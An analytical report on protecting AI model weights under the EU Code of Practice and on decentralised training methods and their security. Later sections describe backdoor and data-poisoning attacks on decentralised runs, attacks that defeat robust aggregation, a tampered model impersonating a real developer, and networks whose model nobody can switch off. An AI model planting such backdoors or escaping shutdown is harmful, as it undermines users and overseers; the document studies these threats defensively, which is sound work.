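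Another objection is that secrecy hinders open collaboration. Open projects benefit when outside researchers can study a model during training and report problems. Commitment 6 makes this harder by requiring background checks on anyone who might read or change the weights, and by limiting who can use them without restrictions. But it does not require secrecy about the code, the data or the training logs. Outsiders could also query a checkpoint through a restricted interface, which preserves much of the benefit except for researchers who need to examine the weights directly.

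The strongest objection is that protecting weights prevents little harm if release follows within weeks. A thief who began copying K3 on launch day through a link capped at 1 megabyte per second would have needed 18 days, but Moonshot published the weights 11 days after launch. Weight security also does not stop rivals from training their own models on a model's answers. Digital Trends reported that White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

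The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model gives some support to both sides. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta lost control over who used the model. But in July it published a stronger successor, Llama 2, for general download, and serious harm from the months in between is hard to identify. Models were much weaker then, so the case is only modest evidence about a frontier model in 2026.

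The objection that weights need no protection from theft if they will soon be public is strongest in the last days before release, once a developer has finished its tests and settled on a date. It is much weaker in the months before that, when nobody knows whether release will be safe. It also does not apply to tampering, which is most dangerous just before the upload. A sensible developer would therefore relax its secrecy as the date approaches but keep strict control over who can change the files.

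### How a small open developer can comply

The Code gives small companies less help with security than with some other duties. They may send the AI Office less detailed reports on their models, make one board member responsible for risk oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. Commitment 6, which covers security, and its list of measures contain no similar concession. A start-up, like Google, has to plan for attackers at least as capable as a team of ten professionals with up to €1 million to spend.

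It does not have to do all the work itself. Most small developers rent their clusters, and the cloud provider then takes care of the building and much of the equipment. The usual division looks like this, though contracts differ:

| Task | Rented cluster | Owned cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, entry controls and inspections | Provider | Developer |
| Destruction of failed drives | Provider | Developer |
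| Updates to the servers' built-in software | Provider | Developer |
| Updates to the developer's own programs | Developer | Developer |
| User accounts and encryption keys | Developer | Developer |
| Registry of all copies of the weights | Developer | Developer |
| Background checks | Each for its own staff | Developer |

Because the developer keeps the legal duty, it should ask the provider for recent security audit reports and a contract that requires prompt notice of any breach. It also needs to know whether the provider's administrators can read its files. If they can, confidential computing would reduce the risk where the provider offers it. Shared scientific machines need particular care because other research groups may use the same storage system.

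A developer that owns its cluster decides who enters the building and which networks connect to it, but must also pay for guards, inspections and repairs, whose cost a cloud company spreads over thousands of customers. For a small team, a good cloud provider will usually be cheaper and safer. A university that already runs a well-guarded computing centre may be an exception.

Measure 6.2 of the Code lets a signatory replace a listed measure if the replacement achieves the same objective. For instance, the Code calls for storing encryption keys on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Cloud customers may not control that chip, but they can often keep keys in the provider's separate key-storage hardware. The Code also lists a method for checking devices that join an office network. A team that works from home has no such network, and could instead allow connections only from laptops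 the company manages. The developer must explain in its report to the AI Office why each substitute works.

The objective stays the same. A developer may not leave stored weights unprotected because encryption is inconvenient, or skip monitoring because it has no night shift. A company's small size can explain why it chose another method, but does not excuse having none.

Measure 6.2 also lets developers strengthen protection as a model becomes more capable. Cedar could begin with strong logins, prompt software updates and a registry of copies, which are cheap and hard to add later. Before its checkpoints approached the level of K3.1 Pro, it would encrypt them, cut the number of people with direct access and bring in outside testers. It would need full protection by the time its model matched K3.1 Pro. METR's sample framework is stricter for some dangerous skills. It calls for RAND's SL3,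 the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, before a developer builds a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

The sample helps a small team mainly by saving drafting time. It lists the Code's security objectives, from tracking copies to responding to attacks, and the developer fills in the specific measures. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the Code. An open-weight developer would also need to add who approves the release, who uploads the files, and how users can check them.

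### Signing the release

A developer can sign a release in the same way as a checkpoint, by putting the hashes of all the files in one list and signing the list. Users can then check that they have the files the developer published. Checking all of K3 would take 26 minutes at an assumed reading speed of 1 gigabyte per second.

Users need such a check because copies of popular models appear under many names. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security altered an open model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing but otherwise behaved normally. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. The fake would have lacked a valid EleutherAI signature, but only users who looked for one would have noticed.

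Sigstore is a free service that makes signing software easier for small teams. A developer proves its identity by logging in to an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes, so it has no long-lived key for a thief to steal. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, which the developer can monitor for signatures that someone else has made in its name. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a tool that applies the same method to AI models.

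Many people run compressed or converted versions of large models, and conversion changes every hash. The person who converts a model has to sign the new version, and users then have to trust that person as well as the original developer. The Code does not require signed releases, and Commitment 6 stops applying when the weights go public, so signing is a voluntary service to users. It takes so little effort that open developers have no good reason to omit it.

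### Sharing the tools

Small developers can get much of the necessary software for free. Suricata monitors networks for signs of intrusion, and Wazuh does the same for individual machines. The safetensors file format stores only the weights' numbers and descriptions of them, which avoids a risk in some older formats, whose files can contain hidden programs that run when a user opens them.

Large open developers can also share what they build. On the day it released K3's weights, Moonshot published AgentENV, the sandbox system in which K3 had practised tasks during post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3开放日* describes it as strongly isolated and able to save, restore and copy an environment quickly. A small team could use it to meet the Code's objective of keeping models from copying their own weights out. The team would still have to set up the network connections correctly, since mistakes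 in doing so caused several of the break-ins in 2026. Publishing the code helps defenders find flaws in the sandbox, but it also lets attackers, and perhaps the models inside it, study the code.

Free security software still needs people to read its alerts promptly, and a team of 20 researchers can't staff a security desk around the clock. Several open developers could pay for one shared response team, much as small companies already hire outside firms to watch their networks. The team would need only the alerts and the power to cut connections, not access to anyone's weights.

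## Can many independent owners train a frontier model together?

Small open developers can share security software, and some also want to share training, which costs far more. Decentralised projects do this by connecting contributors' machines over the public internet. By December 2026, such projects had trained models of up to 72 billion parameters from scratch, roughly as capable as a good open model from 2023. The methods could probably train much larger models, but finding enough chips looks harder.

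### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data parallelism, the most common way to spread training over many chips, several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model. Each copy processes different text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. This is one training step, and a large run can take hundreds of thousands of them.

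A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. In the usual procedure, each machine transfers about twice that amount at every step, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the start-up Pluralis. Data centres can handle this because GPUs in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train in the ordinary way over such connections.

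In ordinary training, machines also have to wait for each other at every step, so the slowest volunteer's machine would limit the speed of the whole run, and anyone who switched off a computer could stop it. During a 40-day run in 2026, Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

### Exchanging less, and less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets the copies drift apart for a while before bringing them back together. Most decentralised projects now use some version of it. One round has four steps:

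1. Each site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. This gives one list of changes that summarises all its local steps, which the site usually compresses.
3. The sites exchange their lists and average them.
4. An "outer" update applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins from the result.

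For M sites, the average in step 3 is:

average change = (1/M) × sum over all sites of (starting weights − new weights)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, one site trains it to 0.90 and another trains it to 0.94. The average change is a decrease of 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, so it moves the weight further, perhaps to 0.91, if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that momentum makes the finished model much better than plain averaging does.

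Compression can greatly reduce the data sent in each exchange. Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run of 2026 by compute, used two techniques to do this (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). From every block of 4,096 changes, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block. This took 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 bits needed for the full block at ordinary precision. The site also kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

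A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. The sites spend less time waiting, and the connection carries a steady flow of data instead of occasional bursts. Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, does not wait for slow or broken sites. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more data. In Douillard and colleagues' simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a form of ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure.

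These savings can reduce quality. Epoch AI cites results in which moving from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. That estimate may be too pessimistic. Douillard and colleagues matched ordinary training using eight groups of chips, for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and their method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. But Google owned all the machines, and training across eight well-run groups is much easier than training across thousands of independently owned sites.

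### A worked example

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Sending it once over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes:

1,120 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,120 seconds ≈ 19 minutes

If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after every step, they will spend more than 99% of their time waiting. Now suppose they compress the exchange fourfold, to 280 seconds, and make it only once every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds:

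280 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 6%

Communication then adds roughly 6% to the training time.

This simplified example counts only one transfer of the compressed changes. If each site has to move twice that amount, the figure rises to 11%. The example also assumes that the connection always runs at full speed and that all sites finish together. Each site must have enough memory for the whole model and its optimiser, which together take several times the 140 gigabytes. The example leaves out any extra training needed to make up for lost quality. However, Streaming DiLoCo could avoid much of the waiting by transferring data during training.

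The time an exchange takes depends heavily on connection speed. At 60 megabits per second, the same exchange would take 78 minutes, almost as long as the 83 minutes of training before it.

Two training runs give a sense of how much the methods have improved. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained in 2024, exchanged updates every 100 steps. Its sites trained for about 38 minutes and then communicated for about 8, so communication took up 18% of the time. Covenant-72B was seven times larger and exchanged updates every 30 steps, but communication took only 70 seconds after each 20 minutes of training, or 5.5% of the time.

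Achieving the Covenant figure probably required faster connections than Lidin and colleagues suggest. They give an upload limit of 110 megabits per second for each site. With their compression settings, each site had to upload about 2 gigabytes per round, which would take 143 seconds at that speed. The limit may instead have applied to each of a site's eight GPUs, which would roughly fit the reported time.

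### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model, which excludes most people. Covenant's participants each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. A server with eight of them rents for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos is developing a rival method, argues that almost no one can join such a run, even if it is formally open to everyone.

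Pluralis and Macrocosmos instead divide the model by layers. Each machine holds only a few layers, so a computer with a single GPU can take part. It receives the intermediate results for a batch of text, processes them and sends the output to a machine with the next layers. These results have to cross the internet for every small batch. In Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, they would have amounted to 671 megabits each time and taken more than three seconds to send over the 200-megabit-per-second connections the company required.

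Pluralis solved most of this problem by changing the model's design. It restricted the intermediate results so that a machine can send about a hundredth as many numbers and the next machine can still reconstruct the results exactly. Machines holding the same layers also occasionally average a small random share of their weights in the background. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of data-centre chips. Slow connections should affect larger models less, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between layers but quadruples the computation.

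### What the public runs achieved

The table covers the main public runs. Compute figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Orion-100B use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. "Vetted" means the organisers approved contributors in advance.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Contributors | Vetted? | Decentralised stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites at once | Yes | Pre-training |
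| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion | – | More than 800 machines | No | Post-training only |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved sites | Yes | Pre-training |
| Hermes 4.3 (Nous Research, 2025) | 36 billion | – | Sites in several data centres | Probably | Post-training only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70 overall, up to 20 at once | No | Pre-training |
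| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, plus the company's own | No, but automatic checks | Most of pre-training |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, 2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 GPUs, apparently all rented by the company | Not applicable | None, by ownership |

Lidin and colleagues tested several of these models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects on which guessing earns about 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and a checkpoint of Consilience scored 24.2%, so neither had learned much of what the exam covers. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests.

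Covenant-72B is the best evidence so far that strangers can train a useful large model together, though its quality is far from the frontier. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) described it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. The run was also less widely shared than its headline figures suggest, with an average of about 17 sites contributing at a time. The count of 70 refers to identities on Bittensor, the blockchain network that coordinated and paid the participants, and one owner could hold several identities. Covenant AI did the final fine-tuning outside the network.

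Pluralis-8B was much smaller but came closer to training on ordinary people's computers, since most of the contributed machines had consumer GPUs. Its training error stayed close to that of a comparable run in a data centre. Still, only Pluralis' own machines held the first and last layers, and the company kept several machines for every part in between. Early in the run, Pluralis' live dashboard showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power, although this share may have fallen as more people joined. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* reports that the company tested a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026. That test took about a sixth of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run.

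Some projects advertise their models' size, which is a poor guide to what they achieved. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens over two days, using about 1/700 as much compute. At the speed Cruz reports, training it on 2 trillion tokens with the same machines would take seven years. Cruz fairly presents the run as a test of the system and defers open participation. Two other size claims are also hard to assess without knowing how much training was done. 0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record, a model with 107 billion parameters trained in July 2025. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four connected sites.

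Post-training is easier to decentralise. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do separately. Each machine downloads the current weights, generates answers and sends back a small amount of text. The weights can be a few updates out of date. For INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines used about four times as much compute to generate answers as Prime Intellect used to update the weights.

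INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, but they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Nous Research had more success with Hermes 4.3, which it post-trained from an existing model, Seed-OSS-36B, entirely on Psyche, its decentralised training network. The company reports that Hermes 4.3 nearly matches its own earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* set out a plan to begin Psyche with approved participants and open the network later.

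These two runs show that a network can adapt a strong model, which is useful because companies keep publishing strong models. They are not evidence that a network could have produced the original model. Prime Intellect itself used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger post-training run of late 2025.

Another approach avoids joint training. Participants in an open competition on Bittensor took the best available checkpoint, trained it further on their own machines and submitted the result, which replaced the previous checkpoint if it predicted text better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes 203 such replacements between June and August 2026, which produced a 10-billion-parameter model. This approach needs almost no communication, but each participant must be able to train the whole model alone, and most of the work on losing entries is wasted.

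### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, studied more than 100 papers on decentralised training for its December 2025 analysis. It concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two basic techniques, infrequent exchanges and 8-bit numbers, so its approach could be improved on considerably. Many of the other techniques have not been tried together on a large model, and Epoch AI expects some to fail.

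The largest decentralised runs of the time used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. But they had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier training grew by about 5 times. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years:

4^5 = 1,024

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, which would be mid-2031. It doubts the trend will last that long, because the trend depends on someone supplying the chips.

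Two earlier networks suggest how many chips a project might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 2020. At that speed, it could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as training GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, since training an AI model involves very different calculations from simulating proteins. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to train a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train a model, so the example only shows how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them.

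From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their 2025 size, and that rapid growth could last three to six years. That period looks too long, because at a growth rate of 20 times a year, even growth of 5,000 times would take less than three years.

### What has changed since

The figures from 2026 make decentralised training look less likely to catch up. Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2025. Covenant-72B, which was already under way then, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Unless a larger run has gone unnoticed, the record barely changed in 2026. Twenty-fold growth would have taken it to about 10^25 FLOP. Even the Swiss model Apertus used about 13 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

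The speed of the network tells a similar story. From the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues published, 20 sites together processed about 186,000 tokens per second, or 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier data centre could reach 3 × 10^20, which is nearly 4,000 times faster. (Epoch AI's article gives a speed for Covenant's network about ten times higher, but its estimate of the room for growth fits the lower figure better.)

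BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April on a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same part of Bittensor that had produced Covenant-72B. If all the parameters were active and the model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the run would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 47 years at the speed of Covenant's network. A design with fewer active parameters would need less compute, but the network would still have to grow enormously.

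### The projects' own case

Supporters of decentralised training mainly argue that it will be cheaper. Epoch AI counts AI hardware worldwide equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, a common NVIDIA training chip, and the largest single site holds less than 2% of that total. Much of the rest may sit idle at times. Cruz expects to use rented GPUs that the provider can take back at short notice, which cost up to 90% less. *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, goes further and argues that the machines already exist, their owners have paid for them, and they can run wherever electricity is cheap.

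The evidence for lower costs is thin so far. Cruz compares $20 an hour for the 16 older A100 chips that hold one copy of Orion-100B with $50 an hour for a Covenant participant's server. Joining Orion does cost less, especially since each owner needs only one chip, at $1.25 an hour. But by NVIDIA's peak figures, the server is more than three times as powerful as the 16 A100s for 2.5 times the price, so the A100s cost more per calculation. The opinion piece also exaggerates by placing the 2026 runs entirely outside corporate data centres. Covenant's participants needed data-centre servers, and Orion's GPUs were in five American data centres.

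Large companies can also copy whatever works. Google developed DiLoCo, and its researchers already use the method to combine chips of different ages and keep training through failures. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead for this reason. An independent network would need an advantage they can't easily match, perhaps free hardware from volunteers, or private data that its owners would train on using their own machines but never hand over.

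The projects want to build models that contributors own collectively and that no single company can withdraw. A model a few years behind the frontier might serve that purpose well, so their political case does not depend on catching up. Such a model could still be powerful enough to matter to regulators. In 100 days, a network as fast as Folding@home could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

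## Which security duties can decentralised training meet?

A decentralised run above the EU compute threshold would have the same security duties as a company that trains in its own buildings. No such run exists yet, and the largest so far, Covenant-72B, used about a twentieth of the threshold amount. Much stronger models are free to download, so the Code of Practice would exempt Covenant-72B from the security commitment anyway. The duties would start to matter if a network tried to train a model stronger than any the public can download. Whether it could then comply depends mainly on who owns the machines and how much the organisers know about those owners.

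### Seven duties in three arrangements

The table compares a single owner with several sites (as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5), a federation whose organisers approve each partner (as with INTELLECT-1), and a network that anyone can join (as with Covenant-72B). It also covers halting the run. None of the four laws on frontier models expressly requires a stop mechanism, but without one a developer could hardly contain a model that had reached outside systems.

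| Duty | One owner, several sites | Federation of vetted partners | Network open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every copy of the weights | Yes | Yes, if partners report honestly | No, if participants hold the whole model |
| Encrypt the weights | Yes | Yes, but partners can read them during training | Of little use, since participants need the keys |
| Control physical access | Yes | Through contracts and inspections | No |
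| Vet insiders | Yes | Yes, each partner vets its own staff | No |
| Check for tampering | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Halt the run | Yes | Yes, if the agreement provides for it | Only if someone coordinates the run |
| Report incidents | Yes | Yes, if partners must notify the coordinator | Only incidents the organisers can see |

A single owner can apply the same rules at every site, so spreading training across distant sites does not alone rule out any of the duties. It does add buildings to guard and connections to encrypt.

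In a federation, contracts replace direct control. The coordinator can require each partner to register its copies, vet its staff, admit inspectors and stop work on request. It also knows who sent each contribution, so it can exclude or sue a partner that tampers with the model. Partners should have to report a breach within a day or so, because the Code allows only five days for an initial report on some incidents. But the coordinator cannot see a copy that a partner makes secretly, and a partner's administrators can usually read the weights while the chips are using them. The whole run is also only as secure as its weakest member. If each of 14 partners had a 1% chance of a serious breach during the run, the chance of at least one breach would be:

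1 − 0.99^14 ≈ 13%

Open networks give up most of this control on purpose. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, whose white paper, quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), describes contributors who "can exist globally and anonymously". Organisers cannot run background checks on anonymous people or inspect their buildings. Lidin and colleagues report that an average of about 24 participants submitted updates at each step of the Covenant run. Each held the full model and could duplicate it at will, so the organisers could not count the copies. If someone broke into a participant's server, the organisers would probably never find out.

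The operators of an open network could argue that they have nothing to steal. Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model, and the Code's security commitment stops applying to weights once they are public. This argument is reasonable for a model weaker than those already available. If the model were stronger, the public would receive each version before anyone had tested whether it was safe to release.

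Because the Code accepts substitutes for its listed measures, decentralised projects have a reason to look for technical replacements for guards and background checks.

### Confidential computing on contributors' machines

Confidential computing could let a contributor's chip train a model whose weights the contributor cannot read. This would help with encryption and with tampering, because a machine running an altered training program would not receive the decryption key. Covenant's participants used NVIDIA B200 chips, which support the technique. Ordinary home graphics cards do not, so a network that required confidential computing would lose many of the volunteers that projects like Pluralis hope to attract.

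The technique is weak against physical attacks, which chip makers exclude from their guarantees. Data centres make up for this with guards, but in an open network the technique is supposed to keep out the same person who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from the protected areas of recent server processors and forged proofs of what the machines were running. NVIDIA's current AI chips depend on such processors for part of their isolation.

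Confidential computing is therefore much more useful in a federation, where it can stop a partner's administrators from reading the weights, and the partner's guards and contract make a physical attack less likely.

### Splitting the model so that nobody holds all of it

Pluralis has proposed another way to keep weights from the people who train them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a network whose members earn a share in a model by contributing computing power. Each member holds only one part of the model, and customers can use it only through the network. The motive is commercial, since a member who could copy the whole model could run it more cheaply elsewhere, and the others would never recover their costs. A system that prevented such copying would also serve the purpose of many weight-security rules.

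Splitting alone is not enough, because a patient member could leave and rejoin under new names until he had held every part. Pluralis therefore alters the parts at regular intervals so that pieces from different times do not fit together. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker collects a complete, matching set as roughly:

(T − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

In the formula, p is the attacker's share of the machines, R is the number of copies of each part, S is the number of parts and T is the number of intervals. Suppose 10,000 machines compete for 100 places, ten for each of ten parts, and the attacker owns ten machines. Without the alterations, the attacker would have about a 94% chance of having held every part at some point in 500 intervals. With them, the formula gives a chance of about 3 in 10 trillion.

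The protection depends heavily on the attacker's share of the machines. If he owned 500 of the 10,000, or 5%, the formula would give a number above 1 and no longer offer any assurance. An open network may not be able to detect that one person controls 500 identities.

An attacker could also join mismatched parts and train the result until it worked. In the team's tests, this took at least 60% of the compute needed to train the model from scratch. The alterations add 1.6% to training time and about 3% to the model's response time. However, the experiments used models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and simulated the network on a single machine. The method also assumes that most participants are honest.

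If these results hold for large models, splitting the model could be a fair substitute for counting copies, since there would be no complete copies to count. Splitting does not stop a participant from corrupting the part they hold.

### Repeating some of the work

A contributor might send invented results to collect a reward without doing the work, or altered results to damage the model. The simplest defence is random spot checks. If the network rechecks 5% of contributions, a participant who sends 50 bad ones escapes detection with a probability of:

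0.95^50 ≈ 8%

Someone who sends only one bad contribution escapes detection 95% of the time. In an anonymous network, someone who is caught can also rejoin under another name.

Long suggests making contributors put down a deposit, which they lose if a check fails. The size of the deposit follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a faked contribution costs nothing to make and earns a reward w if nobody checks it. With a 5% chance of a check, cheating loses money on average if:

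0.05 × deposit > 0.95 × w

The deposit must therefore be more than 19 times the reward. A contributor who earns $10 per piece of work would have to deposit more than $190. This should deter people who only want the money. It is a much weaker deterrent to a saboteur, who may think a backdoor in a widely used model is well worth losing a few hundred dollars.

In *SENTINEL* (2026), Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis found that some attacks ruin a training run within a few steps, before a random check is likely to catch them. Repeating every computation would avoid this but use half of the network's computing power.

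Ideally, each contributor would attach a short proof that the work was correct, which others could easily verify. In 2024, Long concluded that no effective method of doing this existed for frontier training, partly because rounding can make honest results differ.

Covenant-72B instead relied on a scoring program called Gauntlet, which applied a participant's update to the model and measured whether the model then predicted small samples of text better. To catch people who copied others' work, Gauntlet also checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports that Gauntlet had earlier supported an open run of 20,000 rounds that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. In simulations, Gauntlet gave higher ratings to a participant who trained on twice as much data and lower ratings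 to those whose models had drifted from the shared one.

These tests show that Gauntlet can reward effort. They provide little evidence about whether it can detect hidden sabotage, because a model may predict ordinary text just as well after an update containing a backdoor as after one without.

### Combining updates so that a bad one does little harm

A network can also limit the effect of bad contributions without identifying who sent them. Suppose ten participants each propose a change to the same weight. Nine propose 1 and one proposes −50. The mean is:

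(9 × 1 − 50) ÷ 10 = −4.1

A single participant has reversed the direction of the change. The median is 1, so a network that used the median would ignore his update. Covenant averaged the updates, but first scaled each one according to the median size. Here that would shrink −50 to −1 and give an average of 0.8, slightly weaker than the honest result but in the right direction.

Robust methods like these fail if attackers form a majority. If six of the ten proposed −50, the median would be −50. A majority may not be expensive to assemble in a small network. Covenant combined updates from about 17 participants per round on average, so nine attackers would have been enough. Renting a suitable server costs about $50 an hour, so nine would cost around $11,000 a day, although Gauntlet would still have had to select their updates.

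A minority of malicious participants can do serious damage. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) simulated 25 participants training a program to sort images into ten categories. Five were malicious and could test their updates against the defence before choosing one. With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing. With a geometric median, which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. This defence prevented complete failure, but the resulting model was still too inaccurate to be useful. Under milder attacks, averaging did as well as the geometric median or better.

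Robust methods also work less well when honest participants have very different data, because an unusual but honest update looks like an attack. In another test with eight malicious participants out of 25, accuracy was 69.1% when the honest participants' data differed sharply and 90.1% when their data were similar. This is a problem for projects that hope to train on private data, which are likely to vary widely between owners.

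### Detecting sabotage in split models and shared answers

When participants hold different parts of a model, each part computes something different, so the network cannot take the median of all their results. Dolatabadi and colleagues placed trusted machines between the parts to compare the numbers passing through with a running average and exclude participants whose numbers deviate too far from it.

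The team tested the system on a model with 600 million parameters, with three malicious participants for every five honest ones and a mixture of attacks. It caught between 87% and 92% of the attackers, depending on the data set, but between 8% and 18% of the participants it flagged were honest. The finished models were about as good as those from runs without attackers. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 machines, it caught 69% of the attackers. It missed a few kinds of attack completely, though these did only modest damage to the model's general performance.

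The system needs more trust than an open network normally offers. The monitoring machines, the holders of the first and last parts, and everyone who participates in roughly the first 1,000 steps must all be honest. A network that can meet these conditions already has a core of vetted participants.

The tests covered attempts to disrupt training, which tend to leave visible traces. A backdoor can be much harder to notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), one malicious participant controlled one of the middle parts of a 1-billion-parameter model that was split into four. The other participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance. The attack hardly affected how well the model learned this material, but when a trigger word appeared in a harmful request, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. After further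 safety training, the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases.

The participant never saw the training text and controlled only a quarter of the model. The experiment assumed that he knew the starting model and how the network had divided it, which is realistic for a project that fine-tunes a public model. The study is small, but it suggests that background checks may be hard to replace. *PoTS* (2025) proposes one remedy, an auditor who checks individual training steps instead of waiting for the finished model.

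Reinforcement learning gives attackers a different method, because participants exchange written answers and learn from the ones that score well. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested networks in which a quarter of the participants were malicious. Within about 50 rounds, the honest participants' models were adding an irrelevant phrase to nearly all their answers to maths problems. In a programming task, more than half of these models' answers came to include code from a source the attacker might control.

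Checking whether the shared model could plausibly have written each answer stopped both of these attacks, but not one that taught false arithmetic. A second language model acting as a judge did better, accepting less than 4% of the poisoned answers in a sample, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. Neither defence stopped an attack that taught the models to write needlessly long answers. The team suggests a length limit for this. They did not test attackers who tried to fool the judge.

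Together, the experiments suggest that an open network can protect a training run fairly well against crude sabotage. They do not show that it can keep out a skilled participant who wants to plant a backdoor. A single company cannot reliably detect backdoors either, but it can limit who has the opportunity to plant one.

### A model that nobody can switch off

A single owner can stop a run by shutting down its machines. A federation can stop one if every partner obeys the coordinator. In an open network such as Covenant's, the organisers run the scoring program and can presumably end the official run, but participants who hold complete copies of the model could carry on without them.

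Kryś and colleagues worry about networks with no coordinator. Running a large open-weight model for many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres, so authorities know where to intervene. If thousands of independent machines trained and ran a model together, authorities might have no obvious person or place to approach. Some projects aim to build such a network.

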